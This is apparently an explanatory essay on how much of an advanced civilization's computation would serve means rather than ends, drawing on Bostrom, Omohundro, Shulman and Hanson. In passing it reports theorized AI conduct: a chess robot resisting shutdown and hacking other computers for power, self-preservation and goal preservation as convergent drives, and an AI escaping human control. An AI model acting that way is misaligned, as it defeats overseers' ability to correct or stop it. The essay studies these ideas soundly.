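# How Much of a Mature Civilization's Computation Would Serve Means Rather Than Ends

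## What counts as means and what counts as ends

A technologically mature civilization is one whose technology is near the limits that physics allows. Philosophers and AI researchers use the idea to ask what such a civilization would do with a galaxy's worth of resources, whether humans, their descendants or an AI system ran it. Part of its energy, matter and computation would go to ends, the things it wants for their own sake. The rest would go to means, the work that makes those ends possible, such as planning, expansion, defense and repair. Nobody has measured how large the second part would be. Its size matters ethically because some of the machinery doing the work might be able to feel. If it could, even faintly, a civilization might contain a great deal of happiness or suffering that nobody intended.

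The standard example comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Bostrom imagined a superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human brains in practically every field, whose top goal is to make paperclips. It turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Suppose that such a machine holds the Milky Way. Its computers are all means, since none of them is a paperclip. In the early years they design probes, schedule mines and furnaces, and watch for trouble. Later, when most of the usable metal has been made into paperclips, there is less to plan, and the remaining computers are themselves raw material. Whether the machine melts them all down or keeps some running to guard and mend the clips for as long as they last depends partly on the wording of the goal. If the goal counts paperclips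 ever made, a finished clip needs no protection. If it counts paperclips in existence, added up over time, keeping some computers as guards may produce a higher total than turning them into clips, even if they must run for a trillion years.

Such an agent is a *welfare-indifferent maximizer*. It pursues its goal as far as it can, and that goal gives no weight to anyone's experience. Because it has the galaxy to itself, it is also a *singleton*, a single decision-making body with no serious rival.

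### Final goals and the work they call for

A *final goal* (or terminal goal) is something an agent wants for its own sake. *Instrumental activity* is anything the agent does only because it helps reach a final goal. The essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* gives the example of someone who wants chocolate and takes out their car keys so they can drive to the supermarket to get it. If an earthquake destroys the chocolate, they no longer have a reason to take out the keys. So we can test whether an activity is instrumental by asking whether the agent would drop it if the end were removed.

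Moral philosophers draw a similar line. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002), a questioner asks what is good about helping people, then about meeting their needs, then about their pleasure, until the only answer left is that pleasure is just good. But that exercise is about what has value, while a final goal is whatever an agent ultimately wants. An agent can have paperclips as a final goal even if paperclips are worth nothing. So we take a civilization's own goals as given when we ask how much computation it devotes to its ends. How much welfare results is a separate question, which an outside observer who cares about experience would ask.

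Some means are useful for nearly any end. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) called the tendencies to pursue such means "drives" and expected them in any sufficiently advanced AI system unless something explicitly counteracts them. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) sorted them into self-protection, resource acquisition, efficiency and self-improvement, and illustrated them with a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. The robot resists being unplugged because it can't win games while unplugged, and it has reason to break into other computers for more processing power.

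In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that certain aims raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He calls this the *instrumental convergence thesis*. These *convergent instrumental goals* are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. Bostrom objects to calling them "drives" because the word suggests a felt urge. People have no drive to file tax returns, for example, even though filing them averts trouble for almost any plan.

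In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) tested a version of the thesis by modeling agents whose final goals are drawn at random, with no outcome favored over another. A goal is convergent, roughly, if most such agents would have reason to pursue it. Tarsney concluded that there is some truth to the claim that power is a convergent goal, but that the claim may predict little, because an observer who knows nothing of an agent's final goals often cannot rank its options by power. The prediction is firmer for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, and the owner of a galaxy is close to that case.

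A mature civilization has already finished some of the work on these lists. Efficiency improvements, as Omohundro notes, take resources once but benefit the system for its lifetime, so a civilization near the physical limits has few left to make. Four kinds of instrumental work remain. Planning and prediction mean deciding what to build and foreseeing what might go wrong. Acquisition means reaching new stars and taking control of their matter and energy. Defense means guarding against rivals, sabotage and any corruption of the civilization's own goals. Upkeep means repair, error correction and the replacement of worn parts. Bostrom expects colonization, and with it acquisition, to stop when the accelerating expansion of the universe carries the remaining regions out of reach. The other three could continue for as long as there is anything to protect or maintain.

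Nothing in the convergence thesis fixes how much of each an agent would do. The nearest thing to a rule about amounts is what Omohundro calls the resource balance principle: a rational system moves resources among its parts until one more unit would add the same expected utility wherever it went. A small invented case makes this concrete. Let an agent have a budget R, spend m of it on defense and the remainder on paperclips, and keep its paperclips with probability m/(m + k), where k is the spending that buys an even chance. The agent then maximizes

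(R − m) × m/(m + k),

and the best choice is m = √(k² + kR) − k. If k is a millionth of the budget, defense takes about 0.1 percent. If k equals the budget, defense takes about 41 percent. The agent is equally rational and wants the same thing in both cases; only the danger around it has changed.

### A share of what?

The *instrumental share* is the fraction of a stated resource that goes to instrumental activity over the civilization's whole history. The choice of resource can affect the share more than anything the civilization does. Omohundro's efficient agent economizes on energy, matter, storage and time, and the same history can give a very different fraction for each.

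If the paperclip maximizer keeps a billionth of its matter as computers, probes and factories and turns the rest into clips, its instrumental share is one in a billion when measured by matter. The share is 100 percent when measured by operations, the elementary steps a computer performs, because paperclips compute nothing. It is also 100 percent when measured by energy in this example, because the agent uses all its energy for digging, smelting, thinking or guarding. The choice of measure alone changes the answer by nine orders of magnitude.

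Suppose a civilization wants pleasant experiences and runs them on computers. It builds for a million years, then runs the experiences for a trillion. Ignoring upkeep, the instrumental share of its time is about one in a million. If it uses energy a thousand times faster while building, the instrumental share of its energy is about one in a thousand. If its later computers also get a million times as many operations from each joule, which cooler surroundings might allow, the instrumental share of its operations is about one in a billion. Over the first million years alone, all three shares are 100 percent. Saying that "most" of a civilization's effort serves means, or serves ends, therefore requires specifying a resource and a period.

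### Goals made of computation, objects or knowledge

Some final goals are achieved just by running a computation, at least if the right computation is enough for experience. The clearest example is *hedonium*, matter arranged to produce the most pleasure per unit of resources. *Dolorium* is its counterpart for pain. The entry *Hedonium* on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, traces both words to a 2012 essay by the researcher Carl Shulman. For an agent that wants hedonium, running the program is the end itself, so processors used for means are unavailable for that end.

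Shulman's essay compared units of pleasure and pain per joule or per computation. The amount of welfare, positive or negative, produced per unit of computation is *welfare density*. In a reply to the essay, the philosopher Knutsson (2017) doubts that such rates mean anything until someone says what a unit of pleasure is, just as it is unclear what it would mean to ask whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient. One candidate unit in the literature is the smallest difference in feeling that a subject can notice, but a machine built to accumulate such differences might not strike anyone as suffering especially badly. The doubt also applies outside hedonium, because any claim that faint experience in working systems adds up to more than intense experience elsewhere needs a common unit for the two. Knutsson also points out that Shulman's comparison leaves out the resources needed to create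 the hardware and its software, which are a means rather than an end.

Other final goals are to make inert objects. All of a paperclip maximizer's computation is a means, so its instrumental share is 100 percent by definition, and the amount of computation is the more informative measure. Suppose the paperclip maximizer runs computers on a billionth of its galaxy's matter, while a hedonium builder turns an equal galaxy entirely into computers and gives a thousandth of their operations to planning and defense. If the hardware is equally good and runs equally long, the hedonium builder performs a million times as much instrumental computation, even though its instrumental share is only 0.1 percent. On these figures, anyone worried that planning systems might feel would have far more planning to worry about in the hedonium galaxy. The figures are invented, but the paperclip maximizer does have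 a reason to build few computers, since it could make paperclips from the same matter.

Some goals consist of knowledge. Bostrom's examples are an AI that calculates decimal places of pi indefinitely and one that counts the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. The pi machine's arithmetic is an end if its goal is to calculate, but a means if its goal is to have the digits stored in memory. Two machines with these different goals could have identical circuits, yet nearly all of the computation would be instrumental in one and almost none in the other. The sand-counter needs only one number, but an agent whose goal can be satisfied may use its surplus resources to check the result.

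The pi machine also shows that "instrumental" and "unintended" are separate ideas. *By-product sentience* is experience that arises in systems built for another purpose. If the pi machine's arithmetic produced experience, that experience would be a by-product even if the arithmetic were the machine's final goal, because the machine was built to compute digits. A low instrumental share therefore doesn't rule out a lot of by-product sentience, unless the final goal is itself about experience.

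### Work that someone enjoys

Many activities are both means and ends. Glaucon, a speaker in Plato's *Republic*, sorts goods into three kinds: those people welcome for their own sake, such as harmless pleasures; those they love both for themselves and for their results, such as understanding, sight and health; and laborious ones they accept only for their results, such as exercise, medical treatment and making money. Many of a civilization's activities would be of the second kind, such as research by a scientist who loves the work.

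Suppose a planning program needs 100 units of computation, and its builders can make it enjoy planning by adding 5 more. If they would stop running it once its plans became useless, the 100 units are instrumental and only the 5 serve an end, even though the enjoyment arises from all 105 running together. If they would keep running it for the sake of its enjoyment, all 105 serve an end and the plans take no additional computation. Counting all 105 as both means and ends would make the parts add up to more than the total. LessWrong's *Terminal vs instrumental*, an entry on a forum about rationality and AI, similarly warns that adding up the instrumental value of every event in a causal chain gives no meaningful sum, because it may count the same value more than once.

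A workable convention is to assign each operation only to the purpose without which the agent would not have performed it, and to count welfare separately. Oddly, under this convention, a civilization that gave all its planning to minds it would have wanted to create anyway could have an instrumental share near zero and still do as much planning as its neighbors. The planners' enjoyment would be deliberate, so it would not count as by-product sentience, but the need to plan would probably keep it below what the same hardware could produce if used only for pleasure.

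### Within one future and across many

*Optimized experience* is experience that an agent deliberately produces, with resources arranged to make it as good or as bad as possible. Writers compare it with by-product sentience in two different ways.

One comparison is between intended experiences and by-products within a single future. The Foundational Research Institute's *Suffering focused AI safety* (2016) considers an AI that maximizes happiness as a classical utilitarian would. Other things equal, this AI would prefer to cause no suffering. But if it values its simulations of happiness much more than avoiding the accidental suffering of the build-up, it will accept that suffering and behave about as recklessly as a paperclip maximizer. The happiness and the suffering occur in the same civilization, and the share of computation that serves as means directly affects their ratio. A paperclip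 maximizer has no reason to optimize anyone's experience, barring some bargain or threat, so in its future by-products outweigh intended experiences if there are any by-products at all.

The other comparison is between possible futures, each weighted by its probability. Tomasik is concerned with this comparison in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, where he asks whether an AI that escaped human control would bring more suffering than the alternatives. It compares the experience that arises as a by-product in a galaxy devoted to making paperclips with the optimized experience of a very different galaxy that might have existed instead. A future ten times as likely as another needs only a tenth as much experience to contribute equally to the expected total.

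The two comparisons can have different results. A commenter on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a post on the EA Forum, expects the vast majority of moral value to come from deliberate attempts to produce it, with little arising incidentally from economic production, whether or not the AI systems in charge share human values. Even if this is right about every future in which anyone tries to produce moral value, by-products could still dominate the expected total if futures in which nobody tries are likely enough. How likely they must be depends on welfare densities and amounts of computation. Conversely, by-products could be the only experience in nearly all futures, while one improbable future full of hedonium or dolorium outweighs the rest.

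## The view that nearly everything ends up serving final goals

A civilization might spend its early history turning everything it reaches into more probes, factories and power plants, and start on its final goals only when it has nothing left to reach. The instrumental share of its computation over its whole history could still be tiny, as long as the growth used up little of the resources it eventually held.

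In *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* (2012), Carl Shulman argued that a civilization could do this even with a ruthless rival nearby. He imagined two advanced civilizations that begin colonizing an otherwise empty universe at about the same time and near each other. The Eudaimonians like to fill star systems with people living rich, happy lives. The Locusts care only about spreading as fast as possible, and they produce much less welfare, or negative welfare. If the Locusts were bound to capture almost everything, nobody could do much to prevent an enormous loss. If the two split the accessible universe evenly and wasted nothing, the result could be half as good as if the Eudaimonians had it all.

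Shulman expected close to the even split. The Eudaimonians can behave almost exactly like Locusts until they get to the most distant galaxies they will ever reach, and only then start producing welfare.

### The cost of carrying a goal

The fastest colonizers would probably be Von Neumann probes, spacecraft that land, build copies of themselves from local materials and send the copies onward. Whatever its builders want, such a probe needs a lot of information: an AI able to run the mission, astronomical data for navigation, and the engineering knowledge to make new probes and launchers. Shulman estimated this at perhaps many exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Instructions to produce welfare at the end might add one part in a billion. They could be even shorter if the probe carried only an order to obey messages that follow behind the colonization frontier.

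Data storage is also a small part of a probe. If engines, shielding and machinery outweigh it by a thousand to one, increasing the data by a billionth adds about a trillionth to the probe's mass, and Shulman assumed that speed would fall by the same fraction. In the time the Locusts travel 10,000,000,000 light-years, the Eudaimonians travel 9,999,999,999.99. Near the speed of light, the Eudaimonians would arrive about four days late after a journey of ten billion years.

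Shulman considered that lag negligible beside meteorite impacts, supernovae and the uneven spacing of stars. The trillionth is a guess, but the conclusion would hold even if the true figure were much larger. If a journey has 10,000 stops, and construction at each randomly runs about ten years faster or slower than average, most of these variations cancel out and the arrival time typically varies by about 1,000 years (ten years times the square root of 10,000). The instructions would have to slow a probe a hundred thousand times more than Shulman supposed to match this random variation.

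### Why the race ends

Selection for speed has limited time to work, because cosmic expansion leaves only the galaxies within some billions of light-years reachable. In an endless race, any handicap would be decisive. After a trillion trillion light-years, a speed penalty of one in a trillion would leave the slower side a trillion light-years behind, and by then the faster probes would have enclosed it and taken nearly everything beyond.

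Evolution could also favor the Locusts through mutation. If copying errors sometimes deleted the instructions about welfare, some Eudaimonian probes would turn into Locusts. Shulman replied that computers can compare redundant copies and use error-correcting codes, which makes a meaningful mutation many orders of magnitude rarer than in living things. A small number of copies is enough to make errors very rare. If each stored copy of a bit is independently wrong one time in a thousand, a majority vote among three copies is wrong about three times in a million. A vote among 21 copies takes seven times as much storage and is wrong less than once in 10²⁷.

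The remaining danger is that colonists waste vast resources to go very slightly faster. The economist Robin Hanson, whose model of colonization has a much bleaker outcome, calls this burning the cosmic commons. In Shulman's examples, colonists might take apart whole solar systems to build rockets with a one in ten trillion chance of catching up with the frontier, or dismantle clusters of galaxies to build telescopes and send the leading probes advice that makes them a trillionth faster. Locusts behind the frontier would do such things because they have no other use for the material. The Eudaimonians would do some of them too, where the resources gained exceeded those burned. But as the accessible universe fills up, each probe has fewer possible descendants, so extra speed gains less. When only the last systems remain, it gains nothing, and the Eudaimonians can keep those systems whole. They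 could cut back on marginal speedups well before that.

### Growing first and using later

Shulman's argument is about a race, but a civilization without rivals also has to decide how long to grow. Calogero (2020), in *Notes on Optimal Control Theory*, solves a simple version of this problem. A factory owner can sell the factory's output or reinvest it to expand. The price is constant, and the owner wants to sell as much as possible by a fixed date.

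The same mathematics describes a civilization with capital K, measured by what it cost to build, that yields output gK per year. The civilization reinvests a fraction u of this and uses the remainder for its final goals. It wants to maximize its total use over T years:

dK/dt = u × gK

total use = ∫ (1 − u) × gK dt, from 0 to T

A unit of output used for final goals adds one unit to the total. If the civilization instead reinvests it with s years left, the new capital yields at least g × s units before the end. Reinvesting is therefore better whenever s is more than 1/g, the payback time, which is how long a piece of capital takes to produce as much output as was used to build it. The best plan is to reinvest everything until 1/g years before the end, and nothing after that. If the whole period is shorter than 1/g, the civilization should never reinvest.

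At a growth rate of 10 percent a year over a century, the civilization reinvests everything for 90 years and uses everything for its goals in the last ten. Starting from one unit of capital, it has about 8,103 units after 90 years, so it has invested 8,102. In the final decade it uses 8,103 units for its goals. Had it never reinvested, it would have used ten units in the whole century. Means take up 90 percent of the time but slightly under half of the output. Investment never takes more than half of the output in this model, because the last phase lasts exactly long enough for each unit of capital to produce one unit of output.

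Insect colonies that live for a single season face a similar choice between producing workers and the queens and males that reproduce. Biologists who modeled this choice found the same sudden switch. The best strategy is to raise only workers until about one generation before the season ends, then only queens and males. Field observations appear to fit the model.

A mature civilization's situation differs from the factory's in one important way. Growth stops when there is no more matter within reach, but the capital can keep working long afterward. If the use phase lasts D years at full output, the civilization has invested about K and uses gK × D, so the invested share is about

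1/(1 + gD).

This assumes that D is at least the payback time. With a shorter use phase, the civilization would stop growing before it reached the physical limit. Some invented cases show how quickly the share falls:

| Payback time (1/g) | Length of use phase (D) | Share of output invested |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10 years | 50% |
| 10 years | 1,000 years | 1% |
| 1,000 years | 1 million years | 0.1% |
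| 1 billion years | 10 billion years | 9% |
| 1 million years | 1 trillion years | 0.0001% |

The length of the growth phase hardly affects the share of computation that serves final goals, because with exponential growth about half of all investment happens in the last doubling.

The formula assumes that capital never runs out, but stars run out of fuel. For a civilization with a fixed stock of fuel, gD is the fuel left when growth ends divided by the fuel burned during growth. If expansion used a tenth of the fuel, the instrumental share of energy is at least a tenth, however quickly the civilization uses the rest.

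Growth through space also can't stay exponential, because the frontier can't move faster than light. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, the number of stars in reach grows roughly with the cube of time. Suppose, as an extreme case, that every settled star system devotes all its output to expansion until the civilization has settled the last one. With cubic growth, total output during the expansion is a quarter of what the finished civilization would produce over the same length of time. An expansion lasting 10 billion years therefore uses 2.5 billion years' worth of full output. If the civilization then spends 10 billion years on final goals, the instrumental share is 20 percent. If it spends a trillion years on them, the share is about 0.25 percent. Both figures are probably too high for a patient civilization with no rivals, since systems far behind the frontier can do little to help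 expansion and could turn to final goals early.

The work that continues after expansion makes a bigger difference. If repair, defense and planning take 5 percent of output throughout, the instrumental share can't fall below 5 percent, however long the use phase lasts. With a payback time of a million years and a use phase of a trillion, this continuing work would use about 50,000 times as much output as growth. So the growth model supports the claim that expansion need not consume much, but it gives no reason to think that the other kinds of instrumental work are small.

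### Turnpikes

Economists have studied the long middle of such plans in turnpike theory. The subject began with a 1949 memorandum by Paul Samuelson and reached a wider public in a 1958 book by Robert Dorfman, Samuelson and Robert Solow (Khan and Piazza, 2009, *Classical Turnpike Theory and the Economics of Forestry*). In the theory, a planner starts with one set of capital goods and must end with another after a long but finite time. For most of that time, the best path stays close to the one on which all kinds of capital grow together at the highest possible rate. The name comes from toll highways. A driver with a long way to go will detour to reach the highway, stay on it for most of the trip, and leave it near the destination.

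Keeler's *A Twisted Turnpike* (1970) examines how much of the theory holds when production possibilities change over time. In it, the fastest balanced path is a *Neumann ray*, which depends on technology and hardly at all on where the planner wants to end up. So during the long middle period, the best mix of probes, mines and reactors would be nearly the same for Eudaimonians, Locusts and a paperclip maximizer, and an observer could not tell them apart by what they were building. This fits Shulman's picture well, but "most of the time" refers to years rather than output. As the factory example shows, a civilization can spend most of its years on growth while half or more of its output goes to ends.

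On a different kind of turnpike, people consume all along, and investment mostly maintains what already exists. Cass (1966), in *Optimum Growth in an Aggregative Model of Capital Accumulation*, considered a planner who cares about consumption throughout a finite period. The best path stays near a "modified golden rule", which is the level of capital that supports the highest sustainable consumption, adjusted for a preference for consuming sooner. The explainer *Optimal Growth* describes how this path flattens as the deadline moves further away and increasingly resembles that of a planner with no deadline, who goes to the steady state and stays there.

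The difference comes from diminishing returns. The planner spends the long middle period growing if each new unit of capital is as productive as the last, and consuming if extra capital adds little. A civilization that fills the space it can reach moves from growth to consumption, and the view that nearly everything serves final goals depends on the consumption phase lasting much longer, or using much more energy, than the growth phase.

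### Patience and self-control

In a comment under Shulman's post, Hanson agreed that a civilization that controls a large fraction of the early frontier can end up with a large fraction of whatever resources remain unburned. But he said it has to compete as aggressively as everyone else at first, and use a star system for its own ends only when that system has fallen too far behind the frontier to make a difference. Hanson thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

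The answer works for the probes, since a machine can wait a billion years, but it leaves open whether anyone would build probes that wait. Another commenter pointed out that a program for producing happiness in distant galaxies wouldn't benefit its builders, and that probes which only reproduce would be easier to make. Shulman replied that launching the first probes requires mobilizing huge resources, and that Locusts are not an exciting cause. Probes that eventually do something their builders value would attract more support, especially if the nearer ones could also provide defense and send back resources or information.

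In the growth model, impatient civilizations switch to their final goals earlier. With growth of 10 percent a year, a civilization that discounts the future at 5 percent a year switches about 14 years before the deadline, compared with ten years without discounting. If it discounts at 10 percent or more, it never reinvests, so its instrumental share is zero. But such a civilization stays tiny, and more patient ones take everything else. Patience therefore matters to Shulman's argument mainly because it lets those who want something other than growth stay competitive.

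If nothing ever limited its growth, a perfectly patient civilization would have no best time to stop growing and start using its resources for final goals, because waiting another year would always allow more use later. In the model, a deadline or a physical limit makes the switch worthwhile, and in Shulman's argument the expansion of the universe provides one.

### Goals that last and goals that are never full

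The civilization must still want the same things when growth ends. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* that AI with general human-level abilities would make this feasible, because it could perfectly preserve detailed specifications of many different values and run institutions that would, with high probability, competently pursue those values for at least millions of years and plausibly trillions. That is long enough for most of the cases in the table. But error correction only ensures that a goal is copied exactly, and it is harder to ensure that a mind that keeps learning will go on interpreting the goal the same way.

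The goal must also be able to absorb unlimited resources. The growth model assumes that the millionth unit of output is worth as much as the first, which is reasonable for hedonium or paperclips. If extra units matter less and less, a civilization would start using resources for its goal earlier and spread that use more evenly over time. If its goal can be fully satisfied, it may finish with most of its resources left over, and the model doesn't predict how the surplus would be used.

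### Keeping what one has taken

Under the original post, a commenter worried that colonists would have to spend all their resources defending the systems they had captured. Shulman thought the distances between stars would help. Threats might rule out very long plans, such as drawing energy slowly from a system over trillions of years, but the owners could at least use its resources quickly to finish their computation. In the growth model, danger might shorten the use phase without greatly reducing the energy that goes to final goals.

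Later writers generalized the idea of copying a rival's methods. *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda* offers a caricature of how the AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks about strategy, in which an agent has one phase for maximizing influence and another for fulfilling its values. Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) gave the idea its usual name. The assumption is roughly that agents with good values are not inherently disadvantaged in competition, because they can adopt whatever strategy works for others.

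The philosopher Joe Carlsmith questioned this view in a 2025 talk, published as *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*. A utilitarian competing with a paperclip maximizer can do everything the maximizer does until it is time to make paperclips. The two could also agree to avoid a wasteful race, because both want to have resources left at the end. A Locust wants to burn resources rather than keep them, so it has no reason to accept a truce and might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent faster.

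Shulman's one part in a trillion covers only the resources needed to carry instructions, so it doesn't answer this objection, which is about how much each side is willing to burn. The Eudaimonians and the Locusts would both burn one galaxy to win two others, but only the Locusts would burn one to win half a galaxy on average. Light speed limits how much the Locusts can gain this way. If ordinary probes already travel at 99.9 percent of the speed of light, no amount of fuel can make them more than about 0.1 percent faster. Over ten billion light-years, however, that could still put the Locusts up to ten million years ahead, a far more serious lead than four days. Whether they could gain much of that lead depends on how fast probes can travel without burning anything extra.

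The Locusts might also attack. Carlsmith reported that some people are confident that defense beats attack in space, and was surprised by their confidence. A commenter on the transcript put the chance that it does at perhaps 80 percent, reasoning that reaching distant targets in time takes a lot of resources, so whoever arrives first can hold a system using a small fraction of its resources. The commenter therefore expected unrestrained Locusts to destroy about 20 percent of the future's value. This figure assumes that nearly everything survives if defense wins and nearly nothing if it doesn't. The same commenter acknowledged a major counterargument, that the most efficient large structures in space might be too slow to dodge an attack, and that a civilization that had to do without them would give up a lot for its safety even if nobody ever attacked.

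## The view that competition consumes most resources

Patient colonists can use their resources for final goals only if they first keep up with everyone else. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models what keeping up would take. In the model, space is nearly empty apart from scattered *oases*, such as stars. A *seed* lands at an oasis, grows a colony and eventually launches more seeds. Nobody can enforce a claim to an unreached oasis, so it belongs to whoever lands first. Each colony decides how long to grow, how many seeds to launch, and how fast and how far to send them.

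Hanson also assumed that technology no longer changes, that colonists' values either differ or can mutate, and that the expansion has lasted long enough for selection to take effect. Under these assumptions, the colonists at the leading edge will be those whose habits spread their lineage outward at the highest sustainable speed, whatever the first colonists wanted.

### Why the leading edge only breaks even

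The central quantity is the growth of a lineage from one generation to the next,

G = N/A,

where N is the number of seeds a colony launches and A is the number it must launch for one, on average, to survive the flight. N rises with the time spent growing and falls with the cost of each seed. A rises with distance, because seeds break down or hit dust.

A lineage dies out if G is less than one. If G is more than one, it has survivors to spare and can trade them for speed by launching a little earlier or flying a little farther and accepting more losses. Sooner or later some colonists will do this and overtake the leading edge. The race settles down only when G equals one, because the lineage then has no spare survivors to trade.

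Suppose that seeds travel at half the speed of light, and that half of those still in flight fail with each light-year travelled. The invented figures below compare three strategies, each with the longest flight that leaves one survivor.

| Years spent growing | Seeds launched | Length of flight | Average speed of advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 thousand | 10 light-years | 8.3% of light speed |
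| 150 | 1 million | 20 light-years | 10.5% of light speed |
| 250 | 4 million | 22 light-years | 7.5% of light speed |

The middle strategy wins, although it loses all but one of its million seeds. A more cautious lineage could grow for the same 150 years but fly only 19 light-years. With two survivors per colony, it would double in number every generation, but it would advance at only 10.1 percent of light speed. After 100,000 light-years, roughly the width of the Milky Way, it would be about 39,000 years behind the middle strategy, and the good oases would already be taken.

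Losses like these make sturdy seeds very valuable. If the risk per light-year is constant, a seed that can penetrate twice as far has the square root of the failure factor A, so a million of these seeds are worth a trillion plain ones. A colony facing those odds would put up to a million times as many resources into each seed, leaving nothing for art, leisure or hedonium.

Whether all this counts as instrumental activity depends on what the colonists want. If they are expanding in order to make paperclips later, their instrumental share so far is 100 percent. If they want to be at the frontier for its own sake, as the Locusts do, their instrumental share is close to zero, even though they build the same probes. Carlsmith suggested in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* that valuing instrumental goods for their own sake may be a competitive advantage, in which case selection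 would gradually turn means into ends. The model predicts that expansion takes all the resources at the frontier, whether it is a means or an end.

### What the wave leaves behind

Most of the settled universe will eventually lie far behind the frontier. If the frontier is a shell 1,000 light-years thick around a sphere with a radius of a billion light-years, it makes up about three millionths of the volume. The result that G equals one applies only within that shell.

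Hanson assumed that colonists farther back keep the preferences that won the race for their ancestors. Some fall behind through bad luck. Later generations fall further behind on average, although they also grow in number. Because the best oases are taken, they stay longer at each stop and try to determine which targets are still free. But they won't accept very slow growth, so they want to leave an oasis once they have used up whatever supports fast growth there.

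Hanson compared the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks standing. The region far behind the frontier would contain few colonists, some abandoned mines and launchers, and large amounts of unused matter and energy. The model might also explain why the sky looks empty. A 1997 survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars, which Hanson cites, found that surrounding matter intercepts less than 1 percent of each star's light. A wave of colonists might have passed through and ignored the starlight because the benefits of collecting it came too slowly.

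The 1998 model doesn't imply that competition consumes most resources. The Sun has more than 99 percent of the solar system's mass. If colonists took apart every planet and asteroid but found the Sun too slow to exploit, they would use less than 1 percent of the system's matter, nearly all of it for expansion, and leave the rest unused.

The resources left by the first wave might attract a slower second wave with more patient preferences. Hanson noted that a wave moving at 79 percent of the first one's speed would have covered about half as much volume at any given time (0.79 cubed is about 0.49). He did not attempt a full account, which would have to follow several such waves, each using what the last one left.

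### Those who stay

Ten years later, Hanson looked more closely at colonists who stop racing to expand in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*. If every colony spends all its resources on seeds, the regions behind the frontier are dead. But if colonies occasionally hold back a tiny fraction of their resources and leave some settlers in place, those regions become "lively and full." Settlers don't need to stay at every oasis, because a few scattered colonies could develop and then send out seeds to repopulate the neighborhood.

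Selection works only weakly against leaving a caretaker behind, and much more strongly against cautiously stopping a light-year short on each flight. In the example above, suppose a lineage keeps one seed in every million at home to start again. The remaining seeds must make a very slightly shorter flight to break even. After 100,000 light-years and some 950,000 years of travel, the lineage would be about 20 days late. Holding back one seed in a thousand would make it about 54 years late.

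Hanson also assumed that even a moderately developed oasis can defend itself with far fewer resources than an attacker would need to conquer it, though long-range weapons might still destroy it. If so, the first colonists to stay at an oasis keep it. The mix of goals across most of settled space then depends on which frontier colonists left settlers behind and what those settlers wanted. Hanson called such choices somewhat arbitrary because the race had so little influence on them. The settlers could be hedonists, paperclip makers, monks, or Eudaimonians who had matched the Locusts' pace for as long as speed mattered.

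Competition at the frontier can therefore be as ruthless as in the model while most of the remaining resources go to final goals. How much remains depends on whether stars really do burn too slowly. Hanson expected selection among the settled colonies to matter eventually, and left that question open.

### Agents that spend nothing on what we value

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) examines competition inside settled space. It describes two futures in which technology and complexity keep advancing while the things worth having disappear. Bostrom used these scenarios to weaken the assumption that evolution tends toward such things, not to predict that competition would end badly.

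Both futures involve *uploads*, which are minds made by scanning a human brain and running it as software. In the first, uploads outsource parts of themselves. An upload that can rent a better arithmetic module doesn't need to know arithmetic, and the same goes for language and eventually for decisions about its own life. Uploads that insist on doing these things themselves lose out to more efficient competitors. If the best arrangement of modules is nothing like a human mind, the result might be a rich and intricate society in which nobody is conscious. In the second future, the workers are conscious, but they spend all their time on repetitive drudgery because humor, friendship and play no longer help anyone compete.

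The instrumental share is close to 100 percent in both futures, but the first contains no by-product sentience, while in the second nearly all experience is a by-product. So even if we were sure that competition drives the instrumental share toward 100 percent, we could not infer from that how much suffering or happiness comes with it.

Population growth would make the pressure severe. Uploads can copy themselves almost instantly, while the volume within a civilization's reach grows only about eightfold between its thousandth and two-thousandth year of expansion. Over the same period, a population that doubled every year would grow by a factor of about 10³⁰¹ if it had the resources. Unless society limits reproduction, poverty would stop this growth. Average income would fall until uploads could no longer afford to copy themselves often, and nobody would have much left for anything except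 work and survival.

Bostrom considered one reason for hope, which is that much of what people enjoy may have evolved as display, like the peacock's tail, and future minds might still need to show off. But an auditor could verify a mind's abilities with fewer resources than the mind would need to demonstrate them in a poem, and some displays only waste resources, such as the ceremonies in which rival chiefs of the Kwakiutl, a people of the Pacific Northwest, destroyed their own wealth.

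In a talk, Carlsmith distinguishes the labor an agent uses from the values that direct it, which offers another way to avoid this outcome. An owner could use mindless modules for all the work and spend the profits on conscious beings elsewhere. This removes the competitive disadvantage of employing inefficient minds, but not the disadvantage of spending profits, since a rival who reinvests all of them grows faster.

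That penalty is easy to calculate if both sides keep what they own. Suppose two agents start with equal capital, and one reinvests all its income while the other spends a fraction c of it on things it values. By the time the first has multiplied its capital by M, the second has M^(−c) times as much as the first. If M is 10³⁰, roughly the step from a hundred million tonnes of machinery to the mass of all the stars in the Milky Way, an agent that spends 1 percent of its income ends up with half as much as its rival. One that spends 10 percent ends up with a thousandth as much, and one that spends half ends up with 10⁻¹⁵ as much. An agent can therefore spend a small fraction of its income on things it values and still keep a substantial share, and it can always postpone such spending until growth is over.

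The calculation fails if the strong can take from the weak. Selection then continues after growth ends, with no limit on how far it goes. Bostrom doubted that *eudaemonic* agents, which keep their consciousness and hobbies, could hold off more efficient neighbors forever. Even if they could, their share of total resources would shrink as others claimed everything not yet owned, and he considered that a disaster too.

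### Why Bostrom wanted a singleton

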